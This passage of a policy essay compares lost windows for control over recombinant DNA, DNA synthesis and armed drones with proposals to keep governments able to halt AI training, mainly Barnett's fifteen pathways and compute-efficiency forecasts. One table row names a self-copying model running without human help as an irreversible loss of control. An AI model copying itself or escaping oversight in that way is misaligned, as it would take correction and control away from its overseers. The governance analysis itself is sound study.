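Federal spending nearly doubled over those nine years, but industry spending tripled, so NIH had less influence over the field even though it had more money to withhold from those who broke its rules.

### What Asilomar left out

Critics of Asilomar object that it treated genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory safety. During the meeting, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter asking for a longer pause and for public participation in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. According to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, Senator Kennedy complained that the participants were making public policy in private. Yi quotes a participant who later regretted that the meeting "did little or nothing about the broader issues" of big business in biotechnology.

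Researchers from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle attended, but the rules that followed did not bind their employers. The National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies used their regulatory powers to make private laboratories comply, but Johnson and Walters describe compliance as voluntary. Their account fits the dates better, since the Food and Drug Administration did not announce until December 1978 that it intended to propose regulations.

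Walters accepts that the invitation list was narrow but thinks the caution was reasonable given what scientists knew. He estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most. He responds better to the complaint that the rules were too strict than to the complaint that they covered too few people. Grant conditions were quick to introduce because they needed no new law, but once scientists stopped worrying about accidents, there was little pressure to pass a law for people the conditions didn't cover.

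### The companies that make DNA

Control later became possible at another point in the supply chain, because companies now make DNA to order and can check who is buying it and whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the American effort from 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, through the voluntary screening that followed. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 it ordered that policy revised or replaced, and it issued the new version on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers to these researchers must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or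 more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Like the 1976 guidelines, it does not cover privately funded laboratories. Leading AI companies and American DNA manufacturers have called for a law requiring screening, and bills are before both chambers of Congress.

This is a new window for a different option, because screening does not restore control over cutting and joining existing DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in *China Science Daily*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that someone could order short fragments from several suppliers and assemble them.

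The new window could also close because benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a company. The policy requires new machines to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, but it only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace machines already in use. The number of unscreened machines in laboratories is therefore a useful early sign of how long control through suppliers will last.

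## The spread of armed and commercial drones

Drones include both missile-firing aircraft with the wingspan of a light plane and hobbyist quadcopters carrying grenades. Governments could try to limit the spread of the large aircraft by refusing to export them, as the United States did for years. Limiting quadcopters would have meant restricting civilian products that anyone could buy. Export limits on large drones lost most of their effect within about a decade, as other countries began to sell them. Restricting small drones may have been realistic for no more than about four years.

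### Export rules written for missiles

The main international limit on large drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles and other unmanned craft that could deliver nuclear weapons. The partners later extended the rules to cover biological and chemical weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the regime is a voluntary arrangement among now 35 partner countries, each of which applies the agreed guidelines through its own export laws.

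The guidelines are strictest for Category I, which includes any drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Partners should have "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these drones, and they may not export factories for making them. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload, and partners have much more freedom to sell them.

Treating drones as missiles made sense in 1987, when most drones were built for one-way flights or very short surveillance missions. But the same limits later applied to the American Predator and Reaper, which can stay in the air for hours, fire missiles and return to base. A rule about delivering nuclear weapons had become the main restriction on exporting drones for conventional strikes, and much of the argument since has been about whether it works for that purpose.

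The payload limit also left room for smaller armed drones. China is not a partner but agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and it says the drones it exports fall just below Category I. Turkey has been a partner since 1997, but its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms.

### Who bought armed drones, and from whom

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. The full essay, republished by Al Majalla, says that 11 of the 18 bought theirs from China and that nine of them were not democracies at the time. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years.

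In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), the same three political scientists, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, tested statistically whether security threats, type of government and the pursuit of status predicted which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Threats such as terrorism were only part of the explanation. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones. Type of government had no significant effect up to 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the market, which made armed drones easier to get, particularly for non-democracies.

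The timing is good evidence that supply mattered. Fear of terrorism might explain why more countries wanted armed drones after 2011, but a new seller that placed few conditions on how buyers used its weapons better explains why so many of the new owners were autocracies. Still, there were only 18 new owners, and the Arab uprisings, which also began around 2011, may have increased demand among autocrats.

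The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023. Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier. Between 2018 and 2023, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 per cent of these sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. Transfers to Africa rose from about two a year before 2020 to nearly 13 a year afterwards.

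Iran unveiled its first armed drone in 2010, according to the New Lines Institute's *As drones proliferate, authoritarian regimes profit*. Iran has since supplied Russia and armed groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis in Yemen with drones that explode on impact. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, finds in *Trends in international arms transfers, 2025* (2026) that Russia received 73 per cent of Iran's exports of major arms in 2021–25 and the Houthis received 9 per cent.

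*Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, counted 48 states with large armed drones in March 2025, 23 of which had first acquired them from Turkey. Kuwait and Angola expected deliveries later that year, and Croatia and Belgium in 2026. If all four deliveries are on time, at least 52 states will have large armed drones by the end of 2026.

Other counts differ because they use different definitions. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) found 95 countries with military drones, but could confirm only 12 of them as operators of armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues' figures imply that 21 states had armed drones by the end of 2019. Rankings of suppliers vary too. Udinmwen's *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (2026) reports SIPRI data in which the United States and Iran, not Turkey, are the top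 suppliers, together accounting for 86 per cent of military drone exports. A government tracking the spread of drones therefore has to decide whether it cares more about how many countries have them or how many drones those countries have.

### Washington loosens its own rule

From 2017, the United States asked its partners to relax the guidelines for some drones, but they would not agree. On 24 July 2020, the Trump administration unilaterally announced that it would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk among the drones affected. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020) defended the change for the State Department as a new national approach to applying the presumption of denial. Drone Wars UK called it a breach of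 the agreement. President Biden kept the policy.

In September 2025, the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report that this would allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for missiles.

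The 2020 announcement is a reasonable date for when the political window for limiting exports of large drones closed, because the United States, the supplier most committed to the limits, gave up its own strict reading of the rule. The limits had arguably failed in practice by about 2014, when Chinese sales peaked and a buyer refused by Washington could buy elsewhere. Not everyone accepts that it is too late. Drone Wars UK still calls for international controls, and SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* notes that there is no binding agreement specifically on armed drones.

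### Did American restraint create the rivals?

Many American analysts think the control hastened its own end. A buyer whose order is refused can take its money to a competitor and help that competitor build an industry. CNAS (2017) was already urging the government to treat drones more like ordinary aircraft. It later said in a dataset report that adherence to the regime gave rise to Chinese and Turkish competition and reduced Washington's influence over who got drones. The clearest examples are Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which bought Chinese armed drones after the United States declined to supply them, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states* recounts, and later turned to Turkey.

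CNAS's own figures show that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after it relaxed its restraint in 2020. If that restraint had been the main cause, relaxing it should have won back customers. The figures are only partial evidence against the argument, because other American restrictions remained and competitors were by then well established.

The rivals also had their own reasons to enter the market. The New Lines Institute argues that drones attracted Turkey and Iran because the two countries could innovate with a new kind of aircraft instead of trying to catch up with advanced fighters. Sezer and Gumrukcu (2026), in *Turkey targets more defence sales as West rearms, alliances shift*, trace Turkey's success to two decades of state investment and report that many buyers find its weapons cheaper, quicker to arrive and more adaptable. Iran has been under American sanctions for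 decades and would have needed its own drones regardless of what the United States sold to other countries.

Selling more American drones would also have spread armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues, who think American restrictions failed and put democratic allies at a disadvantage, expected looser rules to speed up proliferation. Their criticism is strongest if the aim was to keep influence over buyers. If the aim was to keep armed drones scarce, abandoning American restraint could not have helped, though restraint could work only if other suppliers cooperated.

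American refusals probably increased Chinese sales in the Gulf, but they explain much less about the Turkish and Iranian industries. A government could measure the effect by recording what share of refused buyers get a similar weapon elsewhere, and how quickly. A rising share would show that refusals were increasingly diverting sales rather than preventing them. The legal test of foreign availability failed to detect the loss of control over supercomputers. It would have detected the loss of control over drones, but only once the Chinese drones were on sale.

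### Small drones from civilian parts

The small drones came from the hobby market. In January 2013, the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a ready-to-fly quadcopter that cost about $700. The Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) notes that DJI went on to capture much of the world market for high-performance commercial drones, although the company opposes their military use.

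Armed groups soon adopted commercial drones. *Violent Skies*, a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes drone use by both sides in the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014. According to *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), Islamic State was the first insurgent group to use drones on a large scale. In October 2016, one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq when it exploded as they took it apart. The attack came less than four years after the Phantom's launch.

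After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, weapons that had been improvised began to be produced on an industrial scale. DJI suspended business in both countries that April, but Ukraine kept using the company's Mavic quadcopters, which allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026) prices at under $4,910. Ukrainian workshops also built first-person-view drones for a few hundred dollars each. A pilot steers these drones into a target through a video link. Ukraine's defence ministry reported that Ukrainian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025.

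These methods then spread to West Africa. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, Reuters, 2026) reports that a spokesman for Malian separatists said Ukrainians gave them a 30-day course in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups. The separatists first used exploding drones in battle about ten months after the course. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate that has fought alongside them, started its drone attacks in September 2023, when its quadcopter dropped two bombs that failed to explode. By mid-November 2026, JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks.

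Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports that the number of armed groups worldwide that had launched at least one drone attack rose from six to 91 between 2018 and 2023, while the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40. ACLED, which records political violence, counts 469 armed groups that had used drones in attacks over the previous five years in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), 58 of them for the first time in 2025. This total is cumulative and includes gangs and militias, so it does not show a fivefold rise since 2023.

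A capable quadcopter was already affordable in 2013, a decade before the surge in the Sahel, so price alone does not explain the timing. Practical knowledge seems to have been scarcer than hardware. *The empirical determinants of violent nonstate actor drone adoption*, a study of 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019, finds that a group's ties to other groups are the strongest predictor of whether it starts a drone programme. Reports of foreign trainers may therefore be a better local warning than quadcopter prices, though in Mali they gave only ten months' warning.

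### Is there still a chokepoint in the parts?

A small drone needs motors, a battery, a radio and a circuit board, called a flight controller, that keeps it stable. Chinese factories make most of these parts, so China might seem able to restrict small drones by limiting the supply of parts, even though nobody can control the finished product.

China has tried to use some of its power over the drone supply. From September 2023, it required licences to export certain drone engines, thermal cameras, lasers and radio equipment. The engine rule applied only above 16 kilowatts, far more than the power of a small quadcopter's motors. A year later, China dropped a temporary licensing requirement for some consumer drones but prohibited exporters from selling any civilian drone that they knew was for military use. In October 2024, it sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, which lost its battery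 supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone.

Skydio's difficulties show that a parts embargo can hurt a known company that needs large, regular deliveries. An insurgent group needs far fewer parts. JNIM's 187 attacks over about 38 months amount to roughly five a month, and smugglers could easily carry enough parts for that. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026), a United Nations study of Myanmar, attributes the rapid spread of drones among armed groups there partly to widely available components and openly shared knowledge. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which led the overthrow of Syria's government in 2024, made parts with 3D printers in its own drone workshops, according to Paterson and Khalil.

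Restricting these parts can therefore still limit how many drones a country mass-produces, but it cannot keep drones from insurgents. Because China largely controls the supply, other governments could restrict the parts effectively only with its cooperation. Every Chinese embargo also gives those governments a reason to build their own factories, just as American refusals helped Chinese drone makers.

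### How much warning the signals gave

The arrival of new suppliers was the earliest warning sign for large armed drones. The table compares its timing with both the 2014 peak in Chinese sales and the 2020 American decision.

| Signal | Year | Years before 2014 | Years before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey's two decades of state investment begin | About 2006 | 8 | 14 |
| Iran unveils an armed drone | 2010 | 4 | 10 |
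| China enters the export market | 2011 | 3 | 9 |
| United States asks partners to relax the rules | 2017 | None | 3 |

State investment is the earliest visible signal but also the most likely to be a false alarm, because many national arms programmes never find a foreign customer. China's first exports were much stronger evidence, but they came only about three years before the limits stopped working, which was probably too little time to respond. The regime's partners failed to agree even on loosening the rules between 2017 and 2020, and a tighter agreement would have needed the participation of China, which was gaining customers.

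Prices were not a clear warning sign for large drones. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* puts Morocco's 2021 purchase of 13 TB2s at $70 million, or $5.4 million each. Poland agreed the same year to pay $270 million for 24, or $11.3 million each, but its contract included missiles, ground stations and training. It is hard to tell from such contracts whether the aircraft itself is getting cheaper.

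The earliest warning about small drones came from the civilian market, almost four years before Islamic State's deadly drone attack in 2016. The number of suppliers would have been a misleading indicator, because DJI dominated the market throughout. DJI looked like a chokepoint, but it could not control what people did with its drones after buying them.

Analysts who counted only military equipment also underestimated how far drones had spread. Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf* points out that by this measure, the only armed groups with drones were Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all backed by Iran. Warnings about large drones, by contrast, overstated the threat. For at least 25 years, experts worried that hostile states would use them to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, a risk that RAND reports in 2014 and 2018 played down. Most of the damage has come from conventional explosives,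 and governments now put much of their effort into shooting drones down or jamming them.

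## Which developments would take away the option to restrain AI

Nobody can yet check a forecast of lost control over AI against what happened. The most direct analysis, Barnett's *The Closing Window*, presented at a machine learning workshop in 2026, is an argument about the future. He works out what a strict system of control would need and then asks which developments would make each part fail. He took no measurements of his own, so the paper is a better guide to which quantities to watch than to how close any of them is to a dangerous level.

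Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers human extinction the likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of such systems, possibly for decades. Barnett also helped write the draft treaty on which his analysis rests, published in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. His analysis therefore concerns a demanding option, which more developments could rule out than if it were milder.

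### The option he wants to keep

Barnett does not ask governments to stop AI development at once. He wants them to remain able to stop it if they come to believe that going further is too dangerous. They would then have to do six things:

- ban training runs above a compute threshold
- move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres
- check that nobody uses those chips for banned training
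- track the production of new chips
- restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective
- let other states verify all of this.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Developers had already exceeded the training limit with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which each took four to five times the permitted compute. People could keep running such models because the ban covers only new training.

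Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this treaty does not currently exist. They also admit that it would give up some benefits of better AI, end the United States' lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create powers that a government could abuse. Barnett mainly asks whether the treaty would still work if governments changed their minds.

### Why training comes before use

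A finished model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, so many small clusters could run it. To stop people from using it, inspectors would have to find every one of those clusters and check what it was doing. Barnett therefore puts control of training first.

His plan lets people keep running existing models because he does not class them as "catastrophically dangerous". That term covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. Once such a model existed, governments would also have to control its use, by detecting forbidden tasks or by verifying that chips ran only approved models.

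Deleting the model would not solve the problem. Developers train a frontier model on many chips at once and save versions along the way, so ordinary training leaves many copies. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival, because inspectors, who can count missiles, can't confirm that no copy of a file exists anywhere.

Any useful warning must arrive before training ends. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

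The distinction between training and use is also blurring. Reasoning models can solve harder problems when they run for longer, so a developer can add capability without a new training run. Barnett thinks monitoring large clusters might still cover the most dangerous cases, if running models for longer takes enough chips. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would limit running AI as well as training it, and would let an international agency lower the limits as algorithms improve.

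Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use. They see more promise in security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre that inspectors can watch closely. This could preserve some control over a dangerous model, but only if nobody had already copied the weights out of the data centre.

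### Fifteen pathways

Barnett sorts the ways of losing the option into four groups and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Pathway | What would go wrong | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips become untrackable | Too many chips spread to too many owners | Difficult |
| Hardware | New chips become untrackable | Many more factories can make advanced chips | Difficult |
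| Hardware | Monitoring fails | States no longer trust checks on how others use chips | Reversible |
| Threshold | Distributed training | Developers train one large model across many small sites | Difficult |
| Threshold | Algorithmic progress | A dangerous model needs less compute than the threshold | Almost impossible |
| Threshold | New paradigms and longer running | Capability no longer depends on a large training run | Almost impossible |
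| Threshold | Research restrictions fail | People or AI systems keep finding better methods | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Development | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Release | Its weights become public or leak | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Autonomous release | A model that can copy itself runs without human help | Almost impossible |
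| Politics | Dependence and public support | The economy, armed forces or voters rely on AI progress | Difficult |
| Politics | Company influence | AI firms lobby successfully against restraint | Reversible |
| Politics | Refusal of verification | Major powers do not let inspectors in | Reversible |
| Politics | Weak enforcement | States do not expect punishment for violations | Reversible |
| Politics | Geopolitical change | War or new AI powers prevent a US-China agreement | Difficult |

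The five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or files, which people can copy. Most of the political pathways can be reversed, though some only with difficulty. The main technical exception is failed monitoring, because states could use the cruder method of switching off their chips and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it, although they would lose the economic benefits of running AI.

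The grades are Barnett's judgement, and some cover things that behave differently. For example, nobody can undo a published improvement in algorithms, but a government may be able to slow the next one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, partly because researchers would have less compute for experiments. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and supports restraint with more reservations than MIRI does.

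Barnett's list also leaves out developments that would make the option easier to use, such as better verification technology and perhaps a frightening accident. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rival states cooperated fairly quickly. A government that tracked only the 15 pathways would think the option was getting weaker even in a year when it had become stronger overall.

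### How one loss leads to another

Barnett also marks which pathways could cause others or make them worse. Eight of the other 14 pathways could directly lead to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model, which could in turn lead to its release. His table shows how separate trends combine, but it can't show which pathway is most likely because it has no probabilities or time lags.

Chips that governments cannot find could take away the option to restrain AI. At first, their owners may have far too little compute to train anything dangerous. But as algorithms improve, the same chips can produce better models, and eventually somebody could train a dangerous one outside the monitored sites. If the untracked stock doubled each year while the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third, the slowest rate in the range Barnett cites, the effective compute of that stock would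 grow sixfold a year.

Growth in what untracked chips could train: 2 × 3 = 6 times a year

After two years: 6 × 6 = 36 times

The stock of untracked compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency is a more useful indicator than the chip count alone, which would rise fourfold over those two years. Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for a pause, using an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with 10 per cent of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1 per cent in about four and a half.

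A conflict between the United States and China could also take away the option to restrain AI, because it would make both less willing to accept inspections. Without inspections, neither can be sure that the other is restricting research, so the restrictions collapse. Researchers then find more efficient methods, and a dangerous model eventually needs less compute than the threshold. The two governments may later make peace and agree to inspections, but they cannot take the new methods out of circulation, so the agreement helps only if it comes before the research has gone too far.

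A model that can do AI research would also weaken restrictions aimed at human researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands can contribute at the frontier. Its discoveries would make the next dangerous model easier to train.

### Is there really no reliable indicator?

Barnett's conclusion that no reliable indicator precedes a point of no return could mean that nobody knows where the threshold is, that nobody is measuring the trend towards it, or that the warning comes too late. His paper supports some of these claims much better than others.

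Barnett's paper best supports the claim that the threshold is unknown. Barnett writes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before it is trained, or how to tell whether a model could drive dangerous AI development by itself. For the last two he relies on Barnett and Thiergart (2024), *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, which argues that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them after several attempts.

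The 1995 supercomputer study had an easier task because its researchers could ask scientists and engineers how much computing power their work needed. For AI, officials could in principle estimate how much compute escapes monitoring, but they cannot interview users of a capability that does not exist yet.

The claim that the trend is unmeasured is much weaker, and Barnett's own evidence counts against it. He cites figures for the concentration of chips, the growth of stocks in smaller countries and the pace of algorithmic progress. These measure the trend, although his range for algorithmic progress is very wide and its highest estimate comes from a colleague at MIRI. Scher and colleagues expect "plenty of warning signs" if efficiency steadily triples each year. Barnett also recommends that governments track hardware and capabilities, which would make little sense if the results could not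 inform a decision.

Automation of AI research is harder to measure. An August 2026 report by the think tank IFP cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Evidence is mixed on whether automation is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's tests suggest its Mythos models set a new, faster trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August.

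Whether the warning comes too late depends on how quickly governments can respond. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. The table compares those five years with the time until a dangerous model would need less compute than the legal limit. The times in the table are calculated from Barnett's range of efficiency estimates and do not appear in his paper.

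| Compute a dangerous model would need today | If the requirement falls 3 times a year | If it falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |

Only the slow case with the large margin leaves more than five years. A warning could therefore come in time or far too late, depending mostly on a threshold nobody knows and a rate researchers have measured poorly.

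Sudden discoveries would shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2. At the slower rate, another discovery of that size would take 1.8 years off the time remaining. Barnett and Thiergart write that the milder abilities evaluators watch for may appear at the same time as the dangerous ones, or not at all.

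Governments could also respond in less than Harack and colleagues' five years. Scher and Thiergart find that most verification methods need years of research, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. They think developers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews easier to introduce than new hardware, but are uncertain how well they would work.

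Agreeing on how to verify limits on AI may take longer than building the tools to do it. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, because data that proves a country's compliance can also reveal how quickly it could mobilise its chips.

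Barnett's evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than his wording suggests. Some indicators exist, but nobody can yet use them to tell when the point of no return will come. This uncertainty is a good reason to prepare inspections and monitoring devices now, which is most of what he recommends, because preparation shortens the response time. It is a weaker reason to impose the ban itself, because that point may still be far away.

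A government that accepts some false alarms can also choose a trigger for action without knowing the true threshold. Scher and colleagues do this by setting their compute limit deliberately low. IFP proposes agreeing in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky, and moving chips and staff to safer work if companies exceed the agreed level.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and perhaps a good while longer. Over decades, continuing algorithmic progress might defeat the effort, and the surveillance needed to stop secret research might become frightening. This suggests that restraint would gradually become harder and more intrusive, with no single date on which it stops being an option. A government could give up for those reasons long before restraint became impossible.

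### An earlier list, and milder rules

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery's 2024 Cambridge master's dissertation, has a similar list of five developments: small models that need little compute, hidden models that regulators overlook, augmented models that gain abilities after training, decentralised computing and open-weight models. Much of this list reappears in Barnett's paper, but Kembery started from rules that governments already had or were considering, such as reporting thresholds.

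One of Kembery's developments, decentralised computing, has since advanced considerably. In 2024 it played no significant role in AI, and one marketplace for it offered only 85 suitable chips. By 2026, according to Barnett, a group had trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. The size of the largest model trained this way is a simple indicator that observers can update every year.

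Kembery also gives more attention to augmented models, which are old models that developers have improved with better prompts, tools or further training. Kembery cites gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1 per cent of the cost. A published model might therefore become dangerous long after its release. The point of no return would then have been the release date, but people would recognise this only later.

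Barnett accepts that his measures matter less to governments that accept lower assurance, for example through liability law or company reporting. Most of his hardware pathways hardly affect a domestic rule that makes large companies report what they train, but efficiency gains do affect it, and a regulator who lowers the reporting threshold to keep up with them has to supervise many more developers.

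Liability is more vulnerable to the release of model weights. Kembery notes that when a third party modifies a downloaded model and causes harm, it can be hard to decide who is responsible. A developer in another country may also be beyond the reach of the courts. Counting untracked chips would give little warning of either problem.

Barnett treats the training of a dangerous model as almost irreversible, but a rule that developers must test models before release can still work after that point, provided the weights stay secure. Chips become important again if governments want to verify one another's testing. Baker and colleagues studied how to do this for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their methods would not cover a dangerous model that needed far fewer chips.

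Licensing is an option between these rules and Barnett's ban. Just Security suggests that governments could license training runs above a compute threshold and require a risk assessment for access to the largest clusters. Licensing could tolerate a few missing chips better than a worldwide ban could, but cheaper training would still weaken it.

IFP also recommends laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These laws do not require a compute threshold or a count of every chip, so they would still work under most of Barnett's technical pathways. Company lobbying is a greater threat to them, although Barnett considers it reversible. By themselves, they would do little to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, but they could help a government learn sooner that someone was about to do so.

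## A model of how falling costs spread capabilities

Much of Barnett's analysis depends on the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. This fall also determines how many developers can afford to train a dangerous model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) presents a simple model in which capabilities spread to developers with less and less money, while the biggest spenders stay ahead. The model can help a government estimate how long it could control a capability by supervising only the few firms able to afford the training.

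### Access and performance

Training gets cheaper in two ways. Better chips perform more operations per dollar (hardware price performance), and better methods need fewer operations to produce an equally good model (algorithmic efficiency). Pilz and colleagues combine the two in "compute efficiency", the relationship between the money spent on training and the resulting model's performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

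The extended version, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), puts this in an equation:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Both functions improve over time. Performance is measured directly, for example by how accurately a model predicts text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. The paper assumes that a model gains a capability once its performance passes a certain level.

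As compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance, which benefits even the richest developers (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual. The large investor is the first to train a model with dangerous capability X. By the time the smaller company can afford X, the large investor has reached a more dangerous capability, Y. The individual gets X later still. A government therefore has to deal with old dangers spreading while new ones arrive.

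The model makes three simplifying assumptions:

1. Each developer's spending stays constant.
2. All developers benefit equally from better chips and methods.
3. Developers have access only to models they train themselves.

### How long until a small developer can afford it

Pilz and colleagues give no dates, but their assumptions imply a simple formula. Suppose a capability first costs C to train and a smaller developer has a budget of B. Each year, better methods cut the compute required by a factor of a, and better chips raise the operations per dollar by a factor of h.

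Cost after t years = C / (a × h)^t

Time until the cost falls to B = ln(C/B) / ln(a × h)

Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that chip price performance doubles about every two years, which makes h about 1.41. Estimates of a range from about 3, the usual reading of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), through a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, to 60 in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. If the first model costs $100 million and the smaller developer has $1 million, the slowest of these rates gives:

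ln(100) / ln(3 × 1.41) = 4.61 / 1.44 = 3.2 years

The table repeats the calculation for other budgets and rates.

| Developer's budget | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.6 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| $1 million | 3.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| $10,000 | 6.4 years | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |

The large investor also gains as costs fall. After 3.2 years at the slowest rate, $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. Both developers have gained a factor of 100, so the ratio between them has not changed.

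In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability. They want leading developers to use this time to warn governments and build defences. A government that relies on supervising those developers has the same period to prepare.

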